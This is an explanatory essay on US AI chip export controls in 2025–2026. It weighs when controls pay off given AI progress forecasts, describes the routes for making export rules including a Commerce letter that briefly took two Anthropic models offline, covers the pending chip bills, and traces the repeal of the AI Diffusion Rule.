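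China is racing in both worlds, but the right chip policy is very different in each. Proof that China is racing would therefore not be enough to justify strict controls, and the answers to the first two questions matter more.

By late 2026, faster AI progress had made superintelligence look more likely, but Chinese developers were still matching American models within months. If China is also racing, this situation resembles World Three more than World One. Chip controls can still delay China if copying is easy mainly because of distillation or theft, but they are nearly useless if Chinese laboratories have good enough chips of their own. Huawei's small output suggests that they do not yet. Anthropic is in effect proposing to turn World Three into World One by making American models harder to copy.

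The essay is fairer to opponents of strict controls than one might expect from an official who helped impose them. Sullivan himself, however, told The New York Times that Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was "nuts".

### The case for loosening the controls

That quotation appears in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, which the Washington think tank Brookings published in February 2026. Brookings used the first of Sullivan and Feldman's questions to defend the H200 decision. It argued that a chip blockade made sense in 2022 and 2023, when superintelligence seemed a few years away and a short delay to China might have given the United States a permanent advantage. By early 2026, it thought, bigger models and more compute were producing only modest gains, and future progress would come from useful applications, such as tools for coding and legal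 work.

If that was right, the United States was giving up the top end of the world's largest chip market for very little. Brookings added that the controls didn't seem to work well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had built popular models in spite of them. It also cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which it said relied entirely on Chinese chips and matched American models at coding.

The claim that progress had stalled was already doubtful when Brookings wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many tests began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, nearly two years earlier. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models.

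More evidence came within a week. One measure of an AI model's ability is the length of the software tasks it can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a human. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) why this already looked much too cautious. METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had too few long tasks.

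### Faster progress in 2026

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and had interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica notes that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

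METR takes no payment for this work, according to Chan and Huamani, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but it is higher than many people who follow the subject had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

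Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the productivity of researchers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, for example, they now have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
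2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computer experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and the second step relies on a very simple economic model. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

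Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data. If the trend continues uninterrupted, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Brookings was therefore wrong about a plateau, but parts of its argument still hold. American chipmakers lose sales in China whether or not superintelligence is near, and those losses could help Chinese competitors. Chinese laboratories built good models under the controls, even if some used smuggled or rented chips. And faster progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming, since AI could improve quickly for several years and then reach a limit.

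A plateau in AI progress alone would not justify looser controls. In World Five, AI reaches a limit but remains hard to copy, and Sullivan and Feldman still think controls are worth keeping. Brookings treated superintelligence and difficulty of copying as if they always occurred together. To argue for selling more chips, it also needed to show that China could easily copy American advances.

### Too late or unnecessary

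David Manheim, who wrote the forum post Erich Grunewald commented on, argued in 2025 that chip policy fails whether powerful AI arrives soon or develops gradually. If it comes soon, he argued, the location of the chips is already settled, because new factories and power plants take years to build. If it develops gradually, countries will benefit by using AI, and owning the chips will matter much less. Smugglers and foreign data centers would also keep moving chips to wherever the chips earned the most. He wrote that chips a quarter as energy-efficient can still be good enough to run models where electricity costs less than a quarter as much.

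One commenter, who works on chip export policy, replied that this left out the years in between. He thought China might catch up substantially in chipmaking after 2035 but was much less likely to before then, so controls could matter a great deal if powerful AI arrived between 2025 and 2035. Controls would not have to stop every chip to be useful. With ten times as much compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents as China, even if both had equally good models.

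Grunewald's estimates of the delays support the same reply, and he thought controls could restrict China's compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. Manheim accepted the delays but pointed out that some forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by about 2029. On that timeline, an equipment control that took effect in 2030 would be too late.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule can combine these arguments. A control helps only if powerful AI arrives after the control has started to bite and before China's own supply catches up. Let p be the probability of that, G the net gain if it happens, and C the cost if it doesn't. On average, the control is worth adopting if

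p × G > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (G + C)

With a gain of 10 and a cost of 5, p has to exceed 5 ÷ 15, or one third.

The table applies the rule to three people with different expectations. The numbers are invented, but the delays roughly follow Grunewald's. In this example, Washington adopts both controls at the end of 2026. The chip control affects Chinese models from 2029 through 2033, and the equipment control from 2032 through 2039.

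| When powerful AI arrives | Expects it soon | Expects it around 2031 | Expects it late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| 2029–2031 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 2032–2033 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 2034–2039 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 2040 or later, or never | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| **p for the chip control** | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| **p for the equipment control** | 15% | 30% | 35% |

If p has to exceed one third, the person who expects powerful AI around 2031 should support only the chip control. The person who expects it late or never should support only the equipment control. The person who expects it soon should support neither, because both would probably come too late.

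So news of faster AI progress doesn't always strengthen the case for a new control. It would move someone in the last column toward the middle one, where the chip control is worthwhile, but it could also move someone in the middle column to the first. If Todd's extrapolation is right, AI will do nearly all of Anthropic's research a year before the chip control in this example has any effect.

A faster control helps most when powerful AI is near. Suppose a rule on rented compute began to affect models in 2028, and the first person put half of their 60% on that year. Then p would rise from 25% to 55%, well above the threshold.

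The threshold depends on what is at stake, so two officials who agree on when powerful AI will arrive could still disagree about the control. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage might set G at 100, and would then act on a probability of about 5%. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology might set G at 2, and would then require a probability of more than 71%.

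The cost also depends on why the control failed. If powerful AI arrives too early, American companies may have lost only a couple of years of sales. If it arrives too late, they may have lost a decade of sales and helped create a stronger Chinese industry. Suppose the first failure costs 1 and the second costs 8. For the person who expects powerful AI soon, the expected gain from the chip control is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and the expected cost is (0.60 × 1) + (0.15 × 8) = 1.8. The control is now worth adopting, even though powerful AI will probably arrive too early for it to work.

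Manheim would dispute that being too early does little harm. He thinks that if powerful AI is very close, the most important task is global cooperation to keep it under control, and that fights over chips make cooperation harder. If the harm from that kind of failure is 5 instead of 1, the expected harm rises to 4.2 and the export control is no longer worthwhile.

The rule simplifies a great deal. Powerful AI may arrive gradually, and a control could help somewhat before it affects the best models, for example by leaving Chinese firms with less compute to run existing ones. The control may also change the dates by slowing or speeding up China's chip industry.

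### Waiting for better information

Officials can also wait and learn more. Suppose p is 40%, the gain is 10 and the cost is 5. Acting now is worth (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 5) = 1 on average. Now suppose that after a year officials will know for certain whether the control would help, but the delay would reduce the gain from 10 to 6. They would adopt the control only if it would help, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average. With these numbers, waiting is better unless the delay would destroy more than three-quarters of the gain.

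The result changes if officials can undo the control. If they could adopt it now and repeal it a year later with a loss of only 1, acting immediately would be worth (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 1) = 3.4. Sullivan and Feldman likewise advise officials to ask which policies they could reverse if the future turned out differently than they expected, and which would do harm if their main assumption was wrong.

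Policymakers can learn a lot by waiting a year. In the first months of 2026, the evidence for acceleration was still ambiguous. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of frontier AI companies was growing eightfold a year, up from 4.7 times in 2025 and 3.2 times in 2024. But growth had risen partly because Anthropic, which had long grown faster than OpenAI, had become a larger share of the total. By November, METR had much stronger evidence from inside Anthropic.

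However, some evidence is not worth waiting for. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and skilled general forecasters how test results would change their views. Both groups said that AI success on day-long tasks would tell them little, because many already expected it by 2027. But if AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration would rise to 20.5% and the forecasters' to 18%.

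The best evidence may also reach the government late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this only in November. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which, if it worked, would give officials better information sooner.

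Officials also need to know which decisions they can reverse. They can refuse a license this year and grant it the next, but they can't recover chips that have already reached China. Sales of chipmaking machines are partly reversible, because China would keep the machines it had bought, but Washington and its allies could still limit repairs and maintenance, as Anthropic proposes.

Tightening export controls also has lasting effects, as YMTC's campaign to remove American technology suggests. If a government bans sales for a year while it waits for better evidence, sellers may permanently lose some customers.

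Rented compute is the easiest concession to withdraw. Grunewald argued that Chinese developers' reliance on foreign data centers gives Washington a lot of leverage, because Washington could probably cut them off from most of the world's rentable chips. The developers would keep any models they had already trained in those data centers.

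## How an export rule gets made, and how fast each route is

Estimates of how long a control takes to affect Chinese AI usually start from the day it takes effect, which leaves out the time officials need to make it. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter in an afternoon, while Congress can spend years on a bill that has no effect until Commerce writes a rule to implement it. The faster routes involve fewer people, so there are fewer chances to catch a mistake.

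### Why the public usually comments afterward

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, most federal agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a final version. People harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court as unlawful or arbitrary. But Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's work under that law from both the comment requirement and the usual court review.

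Without the exemption, Chinese buyers would learn from the comment period which chips to stockpile and roughly how long they had to do it. Officials may also be acting on intelligence they can't publish.

Companies can still argue in court that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but they can't win by showing that its reasoning was poor. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a textile maker in Xinjiang that wanted to get off the Entity List. The judges said they would step in only for an extreme error.

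The White House can delay a rule even when the public can't. Under a 1993 executive order, its regulatory office reviews significant rules before agencies issue them, and usually has up to 90 days to do so. The order exempts most rules on foreign affairs, but not those "involving the import or export of non-defense articles and services." The office asks what a rule will cost and sends the draft to other departments. The State Department might object that the rule will offend an ally, or the Treasury might object that China will retaliate.

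### The six routes

The times below are typical, not legal limits.

| Route | Steps | Time to effect | Who has a say | Court review | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a named company | Commerce writes to the company | Same day | Commerce alone, if it chooses | Very narrow | Another letter |
| Published guidance | BIS posts its reading of an existing rule | Same day | BIS, and others if it asks them | Narrow, but defendants can dispute the reading in a criminal case | New guidance |
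| Entity List addition | A committee votes and BIS publishes the names | Weeks | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury | Very narrow | A unanimous committee vote |
| Interim final rule | BIS drafts, other departments and the White House review, BIS publishes | Months to draft, then days or weeks | Other departments first, the public afterward | Very narrow | Another rule |
| Proposed rule | The same, with public comment before the final version | A year or more | Other departments and the public | Very narrow | Another rule |
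| Act of Congress | Both houses pass a bill and the president signs it; BIS often has to write a rule | One to several years | Congress, the president and anyone who lobbies them | Constitutional challenges | Another act |

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Officials can also give this notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. Commerce has often used these letters to impose restrictions before issuing a rule. In August 2022, about six weeks before the October rule, it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell A100 and H100 chips to China. It also restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025.

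The letters are confidential, so competitors may not know what the government has told a company or whether the government will treat them the same way. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Commerce was increasingly making major policy through such letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

Guidance is meant only to explain rules already in force, but careless wording can make it look like a new rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It then changed the announcement to warn of the risks of using the chips.

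The committee can add a name to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so any single department can keep a company on the list. A company usually cannot argue its case until after BIS has listed it.

An interim final rule can cover a whole industry, and officials can revise it after reading the comments, but the revision may take a while. BIS answered many of the comments on its October 2022 chip rule in the October 2023 revision. Until then, Nvidia could sell China the chips it had redesigned to get around the first version.

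The Treasury took the slower route for its limits on US investment in Chinese chips and AI. It asked for comments in August 2023, proposed a rule in June 2024 and put the final rule into effect in January 2025. That gave investors 17 months to prepare to comply, but also to finish deals before the limits applied.

No route requires allies' consent, but slower routes leave more time to seek it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their industries. Washington needs these governments' cooperation for its controls on chipmaking tools.

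### When a rule starts to bind

Companies don't always have to comply with a rule on the day it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can apply different parts of a rule on different days, as it did on October 7, 12 and 21, 2022. It can also give existing businesses extra time. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, three days after the public first saw it, but data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

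BIS often adds a savings clause so that sellers don't break the law with goods already in transit. A shipment that is on a ship or plane when the rule takes effect can usually continue under the old terms if it arrives by a set date, often 30 days later. The clause doesn't cover new shipments. A rule on rented computing needs a different kind of grace period, because the chips have already arrived and the customer is using them every day.

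### The letter that took two AI models offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a license before it let any foreign national use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

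Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Press reports traced the alarm to an American company's warning to officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks that exploit them.

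Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he said was the job of another part of Commerce. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He said Commerce has to consult State, Defense and Energy on license applications but doesn't need their formal approval to send a letter.

Anthropic's technical staff began talks with Commerce the following Monday. On June 26, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that Commerce ended the restrictions on June 30, so the order lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

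The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but his order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it mentions letters to individual companies. But that provision applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process, and Congress required that process to include public comment.

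A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't an export if the underlying technology wasn't transferred.

Commerce could reply that access also makes distillation possible. The essay points out that the export regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could, with a lot of work, reconstruct its source code. That argument seems good for ordinary customers but is less convincing for someone who collects millions of a model's answers to train a competing one.

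The order had its effect without a court first ruling on whether it was lawful. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce dropped the order a week later.

If the danger was as serious as officials believed, a proposed rule would have been too slow to help, while the letter worked within hours. But the letter also cut off Americans, who weren't its target. Officials could have learned beforehand that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate American customers from foreign ones. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring access to its products, said it supported a government power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

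Kessler drew a different lesson, saying that other developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before releasing a model. The threat of a letter may therefore influence companies that never receive one.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has spent more than two years on a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access. The House passed one version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

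Ten months later, the bill still had not become law. In mid-November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported only that the bill had passed the House. It isn't one of the three chip bills that the House added to the annual defense bill in December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

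Even if the bill passed, Chinese customers wouldn't lose remote access immediately. The bill would allow BIS to regulate that access, but BIS would still have to decide how much computing to restrict and for whom. Tang and Tran expect that cloud companies would need to check their customers' identities much more strictly.

In November 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS issued a rule that restricts remote access by attaching conditions to the chips that companies export to foreign data centers. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought this approach was "quite doable" overseas but legally harder for chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. The bill would still be useful for those chips.

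The remote access bill also bears on the Anthropic case. Mayer Brown argues that if Congress thinks BIS needs a new law to control remote access, BIS probably lacked that power when Lutnick sent his letter. But the House committee on China said the bill clarifies that export law already covers cloud computing. Because the bill hasn't passed, it is weak evidence for either reading.

### Three bills that moved faster

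Other chip bills may soon overtake Lawler's. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of slower bills try to attach them to it. In December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included three, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

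- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that companies ship abroad.
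- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The bills had been in the works for months, but a scandal sped them up. Jensen Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia had rehired him by the end of the month. Senators of both parties then asked him hostile questions about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

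Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bills on the day of that hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), though nothing about the AI race had changed that week. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

The slow route gave companies time to win changes. The MATCH Act would originally have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but after negotiations it would allow this with American permission. The bill also gives allies 150 days, slightly less than the six months by which Japan and the Netherlands have often trailed American limits, so Washington might still act before they do.

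In return, Congress would get a more durable policy. A president who wanted to trade away the Blackwell ban during those 18 months would need new legislation, unless the act included a waiver. The administration can reverse a letter or a rule on its own.

### The people who apply the rules

Every route ends with the same small staff at BIS, and each new requirement adds to their work. In 2026, the bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. At the July hearing, one Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

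Licensing delays were already a problem. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, in what one official considered the longest backlog in more than three decades. Under a 1995 executive order, departments are supposed to settle an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. Data centers covered by the November rule also have 90 days to obtain a license, so a new backlog could cut off customers whom BIS would have approved.

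More money won't help if senior officials don't want to act. BIS added no names to the Entity List between October 2025 and the July hearing, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count cited by S&P Global. The gap coincided with a trade truce between Washington and Beijing, so a shortage of staff may not be the main reason for it. By late November, Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

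The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company. Yet in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Justice had taken over the criminal case.

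Rented computing is especially laborious to police. If BIS capped how much computing a Chinese customer could rent, the customer could split a training run across about ten clusters. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted thought officials would then need a cap ten times lower, which would bring many more lawful customers under scrutiny.

Location tracking could reduce the work of inspection. Early versions can place a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise to prove smuggling near a border, but an inspector could use it to decide which of a company's data centers to visit first. Nvidia's software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips.

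## Repeal before replacement: the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026

The Commerce Department rushed both to issue the AI Diffusion Rule and to get rid of it. It released the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The department took another 18 months to publish a regulation removing the rule. For most of that time, exporters could not be sure whether an older restriction on Chinese companies had also ended.

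### Tiers, quotas and model weights

Earlier chip controls applied to particular groups of countries. The Diffusion Rule required licenses worldwide, with exceptions based on where a buyer was based and how much Washington trusted it. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes three tiers: allies, which could buy without limit; most of the world, which could buy limited numbers; and countries of concern, which could not buy advanced chips. The table gives the main limits, mostly from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

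| Buyer | Limit on advanced GPUs |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Small orders in the middle tier, up to about 1,700 GPUs | No license needed, and no effect on the country's quota |
| Other buyers in a middle-tier country | 50,000 for the whole country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A company that met US security standards, from anywhere except a country of concern | 320,000 over two years |
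| A company from a close ally that met the same standards | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in a middle-tier country |
| Buyers in countries of concern, including China | No advanced chips |

The basic quota would have filled about half of a leading data center of the time. It would hardly have affected hospitals and universities, but it would have limited countries that wanted to host the largest AI projects. Officials intended this because they wanted most AI data centers to stay in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The quotas also gave Washington something to offer, since companies could get more chips by improving their security, and governments could double their quota by aligning their export controls with American ones.

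The rule added a control on model weights. Without one, a company could train a model in Virginia and copy its weights to a data center in a country that could not buy the chips. Exporters would have needed permission to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to recipients Washington didn't trust. Companies that stored such weights abroad would have had to follow security standards. Open-weight models were exempt.

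### Why officials hurried, and who objected

Officials drafted the rule less hurriedly than they released it. The White House said it had spent ten months consulting companies, foreign governments and members of Congress from both parties. By January 2025 officials had a week left in office, and presumably could not count on their successors to finish the work. They issued an interim final rule that gave companies until May 15 to comply with most requirements and until January 2026 to comply with a few others.

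American allies and AI companies argued that the rule could make the United States less competitive and hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The Trump administration repeated both complaints. In a passage quoted by Kharon, which researches trade and sanctions risks, the administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Poland and Israel, for example, were not among the 18 exempt partners.

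Most of the rule's critics stood to gain from its repeal. Chip sellers would have lost business in any country that reached its quota, and governments in the middle tier wanted data centers. Buyers who ran out of quota would have had a reason to consider Chinese chips, though Huawei had few to sell. Nobody can check how serious these harms would have been, because the quotas never took effect.

### Eighteen months to remove a rule

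| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | Commerce releases the rule | n/a |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule and promises a simpler one | 120 |
| February 26, 2026 | The White House regulatory office receives a draft replacement | 289 |
| March 13, 2026 | Commerce withdraws the draft | 15 |
| May 12, 2026 | GAO finds that Commerce should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress | 60 |
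| May 31, 2026 | BIS publishes guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | 19 |
| November 19, 2026 | Commerce formally removes most of the rule | 172 |

The rule therefore remained in the regulations for 555 days after Commerce disavowed it. In May 2025, Jenner & Block had expected a formal rescission notice soon.

The draft replacement tied its conditions to the size of the purchase. Officials considered requiring foreign governments to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees in return for 200,000 chips or more, according to a document seen by Reuters. A foreign company buying up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from its government. Commerce said in early March that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach it had used with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

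Commerce withdrew the draft eight days after that statement. A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to reconcile AI supremacy with national security.

Such a dispute explains why Commerce issued no replacement, but not why the old rule stayed on the books. Commerce could have removed the rule without public comment and written a new one later. The department had also planned from early on to keep some of the old rule. A spring 2025 agenda entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), gave the aim as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

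Meanwhile the rule remained legally in force. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to examine the press release, and in May 2026 GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress, which could have voted to reject it. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement staff. GAO replied that the policy set aside licensing requirements for every company, which went beyond choosing which cases to pursue.

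Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO can't force BIS to enforce a rule. Exporters still had reason to worry. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the statute of limitations for export violations is five years, long enough for a different administration to take another view. It suggested that companies keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule. A cautious company might turn down business that a bolder competitor would accept.

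Commerce finally rescinded the rule in the same regulation that restricted remote access. It removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept a license exception for manufacturing advanced computing equipment and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How an older control became unclear

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains how the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad became entangled with the Diffusion Rule:

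1. The 2023 requirement depended on who the buyer was. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license, but a Malaysian company next door did not.
2. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule replaced that test for the most powerful chips with one based on destination. Since the new requirement covered every country, it no longer had to single out Chinese subsidiaries, and BIS took these chips out of the older provision.
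3. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement.

An exporter who took the May announcement literally could conclude that the Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a license for the most powerful chips, because BIS wasn't enforcing the new text and the old text no longer covered those chips. The old text still covered a less powerful category, so on this reading the subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the strongest, which nobody can have intended.

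Reuters reported one estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips were involved. If Chinese subsidiaries obtained 300,000 chips as powerful as the H100, for example, that would be about a tenth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese firms.

It is much harder to say how many of these chips Chinese firms would have gone without if the rule had been clear. A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips in Malaysia could try to rent them there. US export controls did not prevent this until November 2026, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

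### BIS's answer, and what it left open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that the 2023 requirement never lapsed. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, it wrote that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect sales to Chinese-headquartered companies.

The legal argument is fairly strong. If the Diffusion Rule was still in force, as GAO concluded, its worldwide license requirement covered the subsidiaries. If one treats the rule as never having existed, the 2023 requirement covered them. The subsidiaries fall outside both requirements only if one counts the Diffusion Rule's deletion of the old text but ignores the replacement.

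The delay is harder to defend. BIS took 383 days to publish about a page of explanation, which it released on a Sunday. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the non-enforcement announcement had created the uncertainty. BIS also later described that announcement more narrowly. In 2025 Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule, but in 2026 BIS wrote that it had stopped enforcing the rule's "new compliance requirements".

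The guidance didn't undo earlier sales. "Bona fide" data center operators could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice" if they otherwise followed the export rules. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator. BIS also didn't settle whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which could matter for a joint venture between a Chinese firm and a foreign one.

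Chip foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, faced a further problem because they have to classify designs that may be entirely new, while a dealer in Nvidia chips can look up which models need a license. A separate rule requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips. They can overcome this presumption in several ways, some of which depend on who designed the chip.

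Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore orders a new chip from a foundry in Taiwan. BIS had confirmed that the subsidiary needs a license if the chip is controlled. But it had not explained how the foundry should decide whether the chip is controlled, or how much the Chinese parent should count in that decision. This mattered because Huawei had earlier used shell companies to order from TSMC.

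BIS's June 17 follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), addressed only which products the guidance covered. The change for foundries did not come until November, when BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. Which ways it narrowed depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### Did the rule have to go so quickly?

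Commerce defends the repeal by saying the rule would have hurt allies as soon as companies had to comply. With compliance two days away, officials did have to do something. But they had been in office since January 20, nearly four months, and formally postponing the quotas would have protected allies just as well.

The February 2026 draft also makes the concern for allies look less decisive. Bloomberg Government reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, whereas the Biden rule let 18 partners buy without restriction. If the draft made no exception for those partners, it would have been stricter with America's closest allies than the rule it was meant to replace, though perhaps more lenient with middle-tier countries. Commerce never adopted the draft, so it shows only what some officials were willing to consider.

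Repeal also brought benefits. Countries in the middle tier, such as Poland, could plan data centers without a quota, and American companies could sell to them. Commerce told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". Those benefits came from lifting the quotas, not from leaving the status of Chinese subsidiaries unclear.

### Did it have to be issued so quickly?

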